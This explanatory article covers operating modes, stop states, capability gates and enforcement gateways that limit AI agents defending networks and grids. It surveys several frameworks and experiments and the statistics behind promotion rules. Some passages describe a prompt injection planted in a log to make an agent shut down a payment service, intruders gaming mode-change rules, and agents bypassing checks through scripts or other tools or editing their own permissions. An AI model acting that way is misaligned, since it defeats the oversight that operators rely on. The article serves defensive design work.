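# Operating modes, stop states and capability gates as limits on AI autonomy in security-critical systems

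## What are operating modes, stop states and capability gates?

Operating modes, stop states and capability gates are controls that an organisation can place on an AI system when it lets the system act in a security-critical setting, where a wrong action, or one that an enemy has provoked, can do serious damage. Such settings include the defence of a computer network, the running of a power grid and the use of weapons.

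An *operating mode* is a named state that fixes which actions the system may take and which of them need human approval. A *mode ladder* is an organisation's modes arranged from least to most autonomy. A *mode transition* is a change from one mode to another, called a *promotion* if it grants more autonomy and a *demotion* if it grants less. In a *stop state*, the system takes no further consequential action until an authorised person releases it. A *capability-change gate* (or capability gate) is a required review before a new model, tool, data source or permission takes effect.

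An operating mode limits what the system may do now, a stop state ends its action, and a capability gate limits how capable it may become. None of them can replace another. An organisation with careful modes but no gate may install a routine update that makes the system far more capable while leaving its permissions unchanged. An organisation with a gate but no stop state cannot halt the system it has approved.

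### Capability, permission and autonomy

*Capability* is what a system is technically able to do, and *permission* is what it is allowed to do. People use the word *autonomy* for both. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is a capability. A mode ladder, however, governs how far a system may go without guidance, which is a matter of permission. Lassiter and Bent also report that "agent" has no standard definition, and that people apply it to a program that calls a tool as readily as to one that pursues an objective over many steps.

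Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, build a governance framework on this distinction. They work for ExxonMobil, and they start from an ordinary fact about offices: an employee may be perfectly able to do a task alone and still have to ask before doing it. They rate an agent twice, once for capability (C1 to C5) and once for the autonomy that the organisation allows it (A1 to A5). The allowed levels are these:

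- A1, "hands on": the agent carries out a small task when a person calls it.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and people do everything else.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way back or some means of limiting the damage.
- A4, "mind on": people set the goal and the constraints but do not approve individual steps.
- A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

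The capability rating limits the autonomy level, so a system at C3 can have A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the system needs a redesign before anyone deploys it. From A1 to A5, the scope of the agent's work grows and people are less directly involved in each step. Permissions don't always increase with the level, since an agent at A1 executes something and an agent at A2 only advises.

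Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use at the company, both running one level below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job (C4), but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt the data systems that depend on its output. The other helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who have some 20,000 written reports a year to review. It is able to act at A3 but only advises, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The practical gain from keeping two ratings is that the company can also move the data system from A3 back to A2 without reassessing its capability. The paper gives no error rates, incident counts or comparison with systems governed in another way, so the cases show that a company can apply the distinction, but not whether applying it prevents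 accidents.

Let *C* be the set of actions a system can perform, and let *P(m)* be the set that mode *m* permits. As long as enforcement works, the system in mode *m* can carry out only the actions in both sets, *C ∩ P(m)*. A mode transition replaces one *P(m)* with another and leaves *C* unchanged. In the stop state, *P(m)* contains no consequential action, so the system can take none, however large *C* is. Every change to *C*, and any change to the sets *P(m)*, must first pass a gate. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a study of systems in which people and automation share control, similarly defines each level of automation by the set of actions open to the automation, so that designers can compare levels within one formal model.

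### An example: the utility's network agent

Suppose a power utility uses an AI agent to guard its computer network. The agent can observe traffic and logs, propose a response, isolate a computer from the network, and revoke a user's credentials. It can take up to 20 actions a minute. If an analyst needs five minutes to read an alert and decide what to do, the agent could complete up to 100 actions in that time.

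The utility treats the agent as a small state machine. The agent is always in exactly one of four modes, and written rules govern how it moves between them. Researchers have proposed much more detailed formal designs for cyber defence.

| Mode | What the agent may do alone | What it may do with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Observe and propose | Nothing more; staff carry out the proposals they accept |
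| Reversible action | Also isolate office computers and revoke office workers' credentials | Isolate control-room computers; revoke field engineers' credentials |
| High-impact action | Also isolate control-room computers and revoke field engineers' credentials | Isolate the last working computer in a control room |
| Stopped | Observe and keep records | Nothing |

A separate program, the controller, stores the current mode and checks every command that the agent issues. Each check is a *guard condition*, a test that the agent must pass before an action or a transition goes ahead. For example, to isolate an office computer, the agent must name a machine that the utility's inventory lists as an office computer. If the inventory does not respond, the controller refuses the command. Refusing a command when a check fails or returns no result is called *failing closed*. The utility has also defined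 an *operating envelope*, the assets, times, data and actions for which it has authorised autonomous operation. Under this envelope, high-impact mode lasts two hours at most and never covers equipment inside a substation.

Suppose the agent is in reversible-action mode, and the utility's rule is that it loses this mode if analysts reverse more than three of its last twenty isolations. A faulty software update makes healthy office computers look infected, the agent isolates eleven of them in under a minute, and analysts reconnect four. The controller demotes the agent to advisory mode. The agent has the same technical ability as before and still proposes isolations, but the controller now rejects its commands to carry them out. The agent regains reversible-action mode only if analysts reject no more than one of its next fifty proposals and a supervisor signs off, which is a stricter standard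 than the one for keeping the mode. Setting the two thresholds apart is called *hysteresis*, and it keeps the agent from repeatedly switching between modes.

Some weeks later, the utility is fighting a real intrusion, and a supervisor has promoted the agent to high-impact mode. Then a storm brings down power lines. Forty field engineers log in from new locations, and the agent attributes the logins to the intruder and starts revoking the engineers' credentials at full speed. The supervisor notices after ninety seconds and orders a stop. By then thirty engineers have lost access. The other ten keep theirs, but staff must restore the thirty accounts by hand. That repair is a *rollback*, a return of the system or its surroundings to an earlier state known to be good. Whether the stop came in time depends on the *override window*, the time within which a person must step in to prevent the harm.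 The window may be a few seconds for an engineer halfway through reconnecting a line, or half an hour for one still driving to the site. When the supervisor releases the agent from the stop, it returns to advisory mode.

Finally, the vendor offers a new model for the agent that can write and run its own scripts. Nobody has asked for a new permission and the table of modes has not changed, but the utility granted reversible-action mode based on the old model's record, and a script might cut off a computer by a route that the controller does not check, such as a changed firewall rule. The gate therefore blocks the new model until the utility has run it on recordings of past incidents, compared its proposals with the old model's, and disabled the scripts. The utility then admits it in advisory mode only and keeps the old model ready in case of trouble. A smaller change might not need all these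 steps, and deciding which changes do is a separate problem. AI developers apply their own gate earlier, based on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or hold a model back.

### Where the levels came from

Grading automation by level began with underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT technical report, reviewed how people could control remote vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed with varying amounts of help from a computer. Later researchers took from it a ten-level scale running from human control to computer autonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split this scale into four stages according to the kind of work the machine does. *Human Trust-based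 Feedback Control* (2020) lists the stages as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each stage can have its own level, so the utility's agent in advisory mode has high automation in the first three stages and none in the fourth. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) credits the four-stage model with shaping decades of experiments on automation. The idea of levels reached the public through cars, for which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014, sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

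Two details of the driving standard also apply to AI agents. First, a level belongs to the feature engaged at the time, not the vehicle, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. In that respect, a driving level resembles an operating mode. Second, the levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever the person actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on but still has the role of driver. Similarly, a mode that requires an analyst's approval assigns her a role but cannot ensure that she reads the alert.

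Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to treating autonomy as a ladder and calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting". On a single scale, more automation has to mean less human control, and the top level looks like the goal. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should seek a high level of both. He also quotes Sheridan himself, who wrote in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. This is a good objection to using a ladder to measure progress, but a weaker one to a ladder of permissions, which an organisation may move up or down as it needs. The stop state fits Shneiderman's two-axis model fairly well, because it adds to human control without reducing automation until somebody uses it.

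### Why security-critical settings are different

Users can undo mistakes in much ordinary software. Zheng and colleagues count an agent's changes to stored program code as reversible, because the storage system keeps earlier versions, but not the commands an agent sends to a chemical plant. The distinction can be hard to draw. They call the repairs made by their own data system reversible, yet they keep a person watching because a bad repair can introduce errors that nobody notices. An action is reversible in practice only if someone finds the mistake before its effects have spread. The utility can reconnect a control-room computer in a minute, but if the operators miss an overloaded line during that minute and the power fails, reconnecting the computer will not restore it.

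An attacker also differs from a fault in being able to study the controls and exploit them. An intruder who can make healthy computers look infected can deliberately trigger the rule that demotes the utility's agent after four reversals, so that the agent can only give advice during the real attack. The intruder might instead stage an emergency that persuades the supervisor to promote the agent to high-impact mode, where false evidence can lead it to cut off the control room. The supervisor's account also becomes a target, because whoever holds it can stop or release the agent. Testers therefore need to check both whether each rule for changing modes responds properly to genuine conditions and what an adversary gains by faking them.

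Stopping an agent can also do harm. While the utility's agent is stopped, malicious software that it was about to contain keeps spreading. If the agent is stopped after it has isolated a control-room computer but before anyone has switched on a spare, the operators cannot see part of the grid. Road vehicles pose a simpler version of the problem. SAE International defines a *minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one of its examples, an automated car on a freeway leaves the active lanes before stopping. In a network or a grid, the safest condition may not be a halt, so the term needs to cover whichever state leaves the least danger when a system can no longer continue its task. For the utility, that could mean letting the agent finish switching to the spare computer before it gives up control.

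## How is a ladder of operating modes built and enforced?

An organisation builds a ladder of operating modes by specifying what each mode permits, and it then needs mechanisms that hold the agent to those limits. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks and cloud services, describes each mode by three sets: the tools the agent may use to read data, the tools it may use to make changes, and the guards it cannot bypass, which are conditions that must be met before a change takes effect. Two modes can therefore offer identical tools and differ only in their guards, as when an agent may restart a server in both but needs a signature in one. The survey found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence higher up the ladder, for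 agents that change configurations or act unattended.

### SecODD: an envelope and four control states

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, took the operating envelope from self-driving cars and rebuilt it for agents that defend networks. A car's envelope might cover certain roads in certain weather. Theirs, here called *E*, covers combinations of four things:

*E* ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses

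Each member of *E* is one authorised combination, such as isolating (the response) a test server (the asset) that holds internal documents (the data) during supervised normal operation (the time). Because *E* is a set of combinations, an organisation can let the agent isolate a test server at any time but a customer-facing server only outside maintenance hours. Four separate lists could not express that. Once both servers, both periods and the isolate command were on the lists, the agent could use them in any mixture. Kang and colleagues give this example for a company's security centre:

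| Dimension | Authorised | Not authorised | What follows outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines; sandboxed accounts | Production access roles; customer-facing services | Two people must approve |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes | The agent drops to advisory if information about current changes is missing or stale |
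| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | Someone must authorise the session in advance |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across a whole organisation; change policy across several customers | The organisation loses its claim to have taken due care |

The envelope can also stretch temporarily. For example, strong signs of ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment), together with fresh evidence that the relevant systems are in their expected state, may allow the agent to isolate a production machine. The formal definition does not quite cover this example, because Kang and colleagues define the stretching condition only over combinations already in *E*, and the example adds one from outside it. An organisation that adopts the idea would need to list the possible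 extensions beforehand, and an intruder who can imitate ransomware might exploit them.

At any moment the agent is in one of four control states, which closely resemble the utility's four modes:

- *s*₀, advisory: the agent proposes and a person decides.
- *s*₁, reversible automated: the agent acts alone, provided that staff can undo the action within a set time.
- *s*₂, high-impact automated: the agent takes actions that the organisation authorised in advance, such as freezing the account under which a critical program runs, and people must review them afterwards.
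- *s*₃, halt: the organisation has suspended the agent and cut its authority to a minimum.

A transition function, δ, takes the current state and an event and returns the next state. Events include alarms, human overrides and failed integrity checks on updates. Because δ returns only one next state for each pair of state and event, an auditor can replay the log and find any transition that broke the rules. Kang and colleagues do not write out the full transition table, and the question of which events should change an agent's state needs separate treatment.

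Their most useful idea is to turn human supervision into a number. The *intervention probability* in state *s* at time *t* is

*P*int(*s*, *t*) = Pr[a qualified person overrides the agent within *τ* | *s*, *t*]

where *τ* is the override window. An organisation estimates it from logs of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, from tests of the override channel and from on-call records. Suppose the utility sets *τ* at two minutes and runs unannounced drills. On the day shift, analysts stop the agent in time in 46 drills out of 50, so the probability is 0.92. On the night shift, when one analyst covers two sites, they manage 11 out of 20, or 0.55. The agent and its mode are the same on both shifts, but the supervision is not, and the utility could reasonably refuse the agent reversible-action mode at night.

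To pass the audit, an organisation must show that the 95th percentile of its measured override times does not exceed *τ*, which means that staff responded within *τ* at least 95 times in 100. Unanswered alerts have no override time, so the organisation must count them as failures to avoid overstating its performance. The probability measures only speed, so an analyst who always stops the agent within ten seconds but is wrong half the time would score 1.

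After an incident, Kang and colleagues combine these elements into a score for how far the organisation that deployed the agent has to answer for its action:

*L* = *α* · [action outside *E*] + *β* · (1 − *P*int) + *γ* · [due-care conditions broken]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights set by policy. The seven due-care conditions include a declared envelope, independent testing, tamper-evident logs and rehearsed rollbacks. Meeting them does not give legal immunity. The score has no term for damage, so a harmless action outside the envelope can score higher than a disastrous one inside it.

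Kang and colleagues apply the framework to a false ransomware alarm. An agent in *s*₁ sees files on a critical server being renamed in bulk, as in a ransomware attack. It disconnects the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that the server's software runs under. But staff are carrying out an approved migration, and the agent has disrupted a service that customers use. Three of the four audit checks pass, because the logs are complete, the override was fast enough and the rollback works. The envelope check fails because the declared envelope did not account for the migration. Kang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the deploying organisation, which had not kept the agent informed of scheduled changes. With every weight at 1 and an intervention probability of 0.92, *L* would be 1.08, nearly all of it from the envelope. They recommend that the agent drop to advisory mode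 whenever change information is missing, and that it require two independent signs of ransomware before containing anything.

They place the agent in *s*₁ in this scenario, yet their own example of an *s*₂ action is freezing this kind of account on a critical system. Staff can unfreeze the account, which suggests *s*₁, but the server is critical, which suggests *s*₂. They do not discuss this conflict, which arises because reversibility and impact are different properties and a ladder of four states ranks them on a single scale.

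In the other scenario, clocks drift during maintenance and employees' time-based login codes stop working. An agent in *s*₂ mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. Nobody is told until the agent has acted, so the human check fails along with the envelope check. Kang and colleagues would disable the revocation command by default and leave the agent milder ones, such as limiting the rate of login attempts.

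All these verdicts come from analysis. Kang and colleagues applied their rules to two invented incidents and took no measurements in a working security centre, where they say the thresholds and weights need to be calibrated. The scenarios show that the framework can locate a failed control after an incident, but it is unknown whether an organisation using it would have fewer failures.

### Setting permissions by action and place

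An agent's most dangerous action need not decide how freely it may do everything else. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets permissions for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running applications across a cluster of machines. Each permission depends on the kind of action and on the environment, which may be developers' own systems, a staging copy for rehearsals, or live production:

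| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic; a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify staff | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

The same agent can therefore restart a program freely on a developer's system but must ask before restarting it on the live one. Even the actions in the row for observing carry risks. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) note that an AI-written search of security records can expose sensitive data, run up costs or mislead the analyst who reads the result, even if it changes nothing. They therefore restrict read-only agents to approved query templates with limits on time and rows, and require a person's approval for sensitive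 searches.

To fill in such a table, an organisation needs a rule. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes one based on five properties of an action: how bad a mistake would be, whether and how quickly people can undo it, whether the decision must come before a competent person could review it, whether something independent of the acting model can check the result, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. The answers set the highest level of autonomy that the action may have:

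| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4: the agent acts, and people hear afterwards or not at all | Easy to undo, low consequence, easy to check independently, and low exposure to adversaries |
| L3: the agent acts within an envelope, and a person can veto | Easy to undo or to check, and too urgent for review; or all but one of the conditions for L4 |
| L2: a person approves each action | High consequence or hard to undo, with enough time for review |
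| L1: the agent advises | Hard to check, with high consequence or high exposure |

Changes to an envelope, and the replacement of a model, always go to people.

This rule is stricter than the utility's own table. Revoking a field engineer's credentials during a storm has high consequences and high exposure to adversaries, and the agent may have only seconds to act. Unless the utility has an independent way to confirm who is logging in, the rule puts the action at L1, even though high-impact mode lets the agent take it alone.

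Isolating an office computer is harder to assign to a level because it can meet the conditions for both L3 and L1. It meets those for L3 because it is urgent and quick to undo. It also meets those for L1 if the utility cannot independently confirm an infection, because an intruder can fake one. The rule does not determine which level applies in such cases. Ghanem's examples tend to favour the higher level, placing isolation of a production machine at L3 where automatic restoration exists and has been tested. An organisation that expects intruders to study its controls has a reason to choose L1.

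### Enforcing the limit outside the model

In a *prompt injection* attack, an intruder might plant a sentence in a server's log telling any AI agent that reads it to shut down the payment service. An agent built on a language model may obey, because it does not reliably distinguish instructions from data. If the only limit on the agent is another instruction in its prompt, the planted text may override that too. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that the attacker fully determines the agent's choices, and requires every control to hold anyway.

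In this design the agent has no credentials for the cluster and no network route to its control interface. It sends each request to a *gateway*, a separate program that checks the request and forwards it to tool servers, which hold the credentials. The utility's controller does the same job. The gateway has to inspect a command's details as well as its name, because changing the number of running copies of a program is routine, but changing it to zero shuts the program down. The cluster's control interface then applies overlapping rules of its own, in case someone has misconfigured the gateway or an attacker has stolen a credential and bypassed it. Network engineers used a similar arrangement before language models. Bilal and colleagues cite VeriFlow, a program that sits between a network's controller and its devices and blocks unsafe rules.

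*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a method for specifying and governing business agents. Its control program classifies each proposed action as authorised, denied or in need of approval, and the agent may not pursue a denied action through another tool or another agent. The utility faced the problem of such workarounds when its vendor offered a model that could write scripts. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that issues short-lived credentials and checks on every request whether anyone has revoked the agent, so a revocation takes effect at the agent's next request even if its credential is still valid. The system refuses and records any attempted action of a type that the catalogue does not define, so that staff can decide whether to define it.

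An agent must also be unable to change its own limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system in which AI agents help scientists run computing jobs. The agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but they need confirmation to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, where a file might hold their own permission settings. The developers added this rule after testing the deployment. They have not moved any class of action to full automation. Confirmation is a weaker safeguard than keeping the settings where the agents cannot reach them, because a busy user may approve a request without reading it.

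Human approval also needs safeguards. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway holds the request and shows an engineer the requester's identity, the reason, the exact command and a preview of its effect. It ties the approval to a *hash* of the command, a short code that changes if any part of the command changes. If the engineer approves isolating computer 14 and the agent then submits a command to isolate computer 41, the gateway rejects it because the hashes differ. Without this check, an attacker could obtain approval for a harmless command and use it to run a different one. The approval also expires, because circumstances can change after it is given. Isolating computer 14 may be sensible at 10:00 but disastrous at 10:30, if it has become the last working machine in the control room.

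A restart that the rules allow may still worsen an outage, and engineers who approve requests all day may stop reading them. The enforcement code may also disagree with the written table. Podala Narasimha's sample gateway rules allow restarts in production with approval and refuse them elsewhere by default, but the table makes them automatic in development. The sample cluster rules refuse every deletion of a running application by an agent, but the table allows some with approval. The code is only illustrative, and in both cases it is stricter than the table. Code that was looser than the table would give an agent authority that nobody had granted. Podala Narasimha lists inconsistent policies among the remaining risks and reports no measurements of how often attacks would succeed.

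### The ZTGuard experiment

*State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (Agbedo and Qu, 2026) reports a small experiment, one of the few on enforced mode changes. It tested ZTGuard, a program that controls how a network's security policy moves between Monitor, Alert and Enforce modes. An AI system can recommend a change but cannot make it. ZTGuard checks who is asking, what evidence supports the change and whether the rules permit it. It then makes the change, checks whether the security devices have reached the new mode, and starts a rollback if they have not.

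Agbedo and Qu wrote 36 scenarios, including ordinary transitions, failed guard conditions and faulty devices, and ran each one twice, once with ZTGuard and once with scripts that imitated cautious, hasty or typical human operators. Both runs had the same starting mode, network data, AI recommendation and faults. Agbedo and Qu scored each run from 0 to 1 for "control", the average of four components. ZTGuard averaged 0.972 and the scripted operators 0.720. ZTGuard scored higher in 26 pairs, the same in nine and lower in one.

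| Component | Scripted operators | ZTGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability of the change | 0.472 | 0.972 |
| Accountability for it | 0.694 | 0.972 |
| Completeness of the audit record | 0.797 | 0.972 |
| Reliable rollback | 0.917 | 0.972 |

Traceability, accountability and completeness all measure record-keeping, and together they account for about 94 per cent of the difference. The main finding is therefore that a program designed to document every transition keeps better records than scripts that often left transitions undocumented. The evidence on recovery is limited, because runs that needed no rollback received full marks for recovery and Agbedo and Qu timed only four rollbacks in each arm. Three of ZTGuard's four rollbacks finished within the 60-second limit, compared with one of the scripted operators' four.

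In the one pair that it lost, ZTGuard correctly refused an unauthenticated attempt to move from Alert to Enforce but kept no record of the refusal, although a security team would want to know that somebody had tried. A controller also cannot make an impaired device carry out a rollback on time. In another scenario, a device responded so slowly that ZTGuard's rollback took 121 seconds and the scripted operators' took 144.

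Agbedo and Qu acknowledge the limits of the comparison. They scored the two arms under different rules. For accountability, for example, they examined ZTGuard's last record but accepted suitable evidence from any of the operators' entries. They later reran the scenarios with two changes to the traceability rule, and no score changed, but they did not align the other rules. No live operators took part, the commercial firewall systems were simulated, and the researchers picked the scenarios themselves. They also fixed the AI recommendations in advance, so the experiment could not show whether the system made good security decisions. They claim that the procedure is useful under controlled conditions, not that it is ready for production.

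### Is a single ladder misleading?

Critics of levels object that a system has no overall amount of autonomy for a single number to measure. This objection has a history in advice to the US Department of Defense on unmanned systems. According to Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing, and recommended a framework with three facets, one of them the scope of control. A Federation of American Scientists summary, *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, also interprets the Board's definition as the automation of a particular function within programmed limits. Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) listed the belief that autonomy has only one dimension among their "seven deadly myths" of autonomous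 systems.

The objection applies to some of the ladders in use. Zheng and colleagues set one allowed level for a whole application, so their agent for repairing drilling data has the same rating when it reads a table as when it rewrites one. The levels also mean different things in different schemes. An agent at A2 gives advice in Zheng and colleagues' scheme, but in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), whose scheme isn't presented as universal, it carries out consequential actions once a person has approved them. An engineer who assumed that A2 meant the same in both would misjudge what the agent could do.

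An organisation can answer most of this objection by setting levels for each function, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did for their four stages of information processing. Ghanem goes further and sets them for each action. Under this scheme, an agent that tests software may attack an isolated replica within an envelope (L3), but a person must authorise each attack on a live system (L2). Agents then no longer have a simple ranking by autonomy. If the utility gives its agent three possible levels for isolating computers and three for revoking credentials, there are nine combinations. An agent that isolates computers freely but only advises on credentials is neither above nor below one with the opposite permissions. An order to "demote the agent" is therefore ambiguous until the utility says which function it applies to.

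Beggs, Tucker and Wang (2024), in *On human-centred security*, drop the single order of modes. In their theory, a mode is a component with its own objectives, data, algorithms and limits, and a way to judge whether it still suits the situation. A system can be in several modes at once, and each such combination is itself a mode, called a *joint mode*. Their example is an emergency service with four basic modes, one for warnings and one each for sending police, fire engines and ambulances, which give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 modes in all. They draw these as a solid tetrahedron, with basic modes at the corners, pairs along the edges, triples on the faces and all four in the interior. The tetrahedron is a simple case of a *simplicial complex*, which is defined by the rule that if a set of modes can be active together, every smaller set drawn from it can be too.

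A point inside the shape represents the system's current assessment. For each mode *α* and state *s*, a number *φ*α(*s*) between 0 and 1 measures how relevant that mode is. In any given state the numbers add up to 1, and together they fix the point's position. The point moves as evidence arrives, and crossing a threshold triggers a change of mode. Someone watching the point can see an intervention approaching, which they couldn't tell from the name of the current rung alone. Beggs and colleagues also give each mode only the tools its function needs. Citing WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack that affected British hospitals, they suggest that most modes of a system should have no command for encrypting files in bulk. They illustrate the theory with three scenarios and leave tests in real applications to future case studies.

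Because of the rule about smaller sets, a simplicial complex cannot require one mode to run alongside another. A utility may want its agent to isolate computers only while a logging mode is active, but if the two modes can run together, isolating can also run alone. The utility would have to build the logging into the isolating mode or add a separate guard condition.

Some modes that are safe alone can also be dangerous when they run together. Podala Narasimha draws on an observation, popularised by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm typically requires an agent to combine exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powers, and a way to communicate externally or change something. If three modes each supplied one of these, a reviewer who examined them separately might approve them all. An organisation that runs modes side by side therefore has to authorise the combinations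 as well. It can allow any two of the three modes to run together but forbid all three, which the geometry of Beggs and colleagues represents as a triangle with edges but no interior.

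## How much evidence should it take to grant more autonomy?

Once an organisation has defined its operating modes, it must decide when an agent may move to a more permissive one. Most schemes rely on a record of successful work. The lower the failure rate the organisation can tolerate, the longer that record must be. About 300 clean runs in a row support a claim that the agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and about 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1 per cent. Both figures hold only if the runs resemble the work the agent will do in the new mode, and in security settings they often don't.

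### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an unusually explicit promotion rule. They work for Pheo, a company that develops controls for AI agents, and they designed the scheme for agents that learn a job by observing a professional. The agent holds its autonomy separately for each skill, in one of four tiers:

- Pre-L0: the agent observes and produces nothing.
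- L0: the agent drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews every draft.
- L1: the agent prepares outputs for use, and a person approves each one before it has any outside effect.
- L2: the agent carries out the skill alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

A skill leaves Pre-L0 when a person authorises it after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion also depends on the agent's record, which the system divides into windows of *N* consecutive outputs. The *correction rate* of a window *W*, written *ρ*(*W*), is the fraction of its outputs that a person had to correct. The agent moves from tier *L*ᵢ to *L*ᵢ₊₁ if and only if

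C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (*H*auth = 1)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The terms are:

- C1, net improvement: *ρ*(*W*ₜ) < *ρ*(*W*ₜ₋ₖ). The correction rate in the current window, *W*ₜ, is lower than it was *k* windows earlier. Weber and Taneja set *k* at 3.
- C2, few remaining corrections: *ρ*(*W*ₜ) ≤ *τ*corr, where *τ*corr is a ceiling that the organisation chooses (and has nothing to do with the override window *τ*).
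- SCORER is true if the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality. Q1 then requires a set proportion of the window's outputs to reach an acceptable score. Without a scorer, Q1 does not apply.
- *H*auth equals 1 once a person has explicitly authorised the promotion and the system has recorded it.

Suppose the utility adopted this rule for isolating office computers, with windows of 50 proposals and a ceiling of 4 per cent. Analysts correct six proposals in the first window, then four, then three, then one. The fourth window's rate is 2 per cent, under the ceiling and lower than the 12 per cent of three windows earlier. The utility has no scorer, so the agent now needs only a supervisor's signature to move up. The agent can never promote itself, but the system can demote it without anyone's approval.

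An agent that needed no corrections in either window fails C1, because zero is not lower than zero. Read literally, the rule could promote an agent that started badly and improved while holding back one that was excellent from the first day. Replacing "lower than" with "no higher than" would fix this.

A low correction rate can also come from a reviewer who has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring reviewers and testing them with periodic seeded checks. The utility could, for instance, add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and count how many the analysts catch.

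Nobody has yet tested the promotion rule. The paper's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, with one AI model writing answers and another scoring them on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received structured material on the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a switch of technique brought it back to 0.957. The pilot tested output quality and included no promotions, so it cannot show whether agents that pass the rule go on to perform well.

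### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent fails each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

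The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, and statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning behind the rule, that observing no adverse events does not show that the risk is zero. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact counts of 29, 299 and 2,995 for three common targets.

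| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still consistent with them (95% confidence) | Failures to expect in 1,000 further actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 29 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 299 | 1% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

The figure for ten runs comes from a later paper by the same two Pheo researchers, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), which criticises the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten runs cannot distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. The paper describes the 26 per cent figure as an upper bound on the agent's failure rate, not the chance that the eleventh action will fail. That chance would be about 8 per cent if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand.

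Ordinary testing can support a claim of "below 1 per cent". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts, is already large enough for this.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, requires a record of about this length. A system can move from level 2, where it acts while people watch continuously, to level 3, where it acts alone within strict bounds and a person stands by, only after "typically hundreds of successful operations" without an incident. One hundred such operations would support a failure rate below 3 per cent, and nine hundred would support one below about 0.33 per cent. No record in the hundreds would support a rate below 0.1 per cent. In a laboratory that runs 50 operations a day, a 1 per cent rate means an incident every other day on average,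 which may be acceptable for spilled water but is plainly unacceptable for a runaway reaction. *Safe-SDL* also simulates each operation in advance and has a separate controller correct unsafe commands, so it does not rely on the record alone. But it gives no target failure rate, so readers cannot judge whether hundreds of operations are enough.

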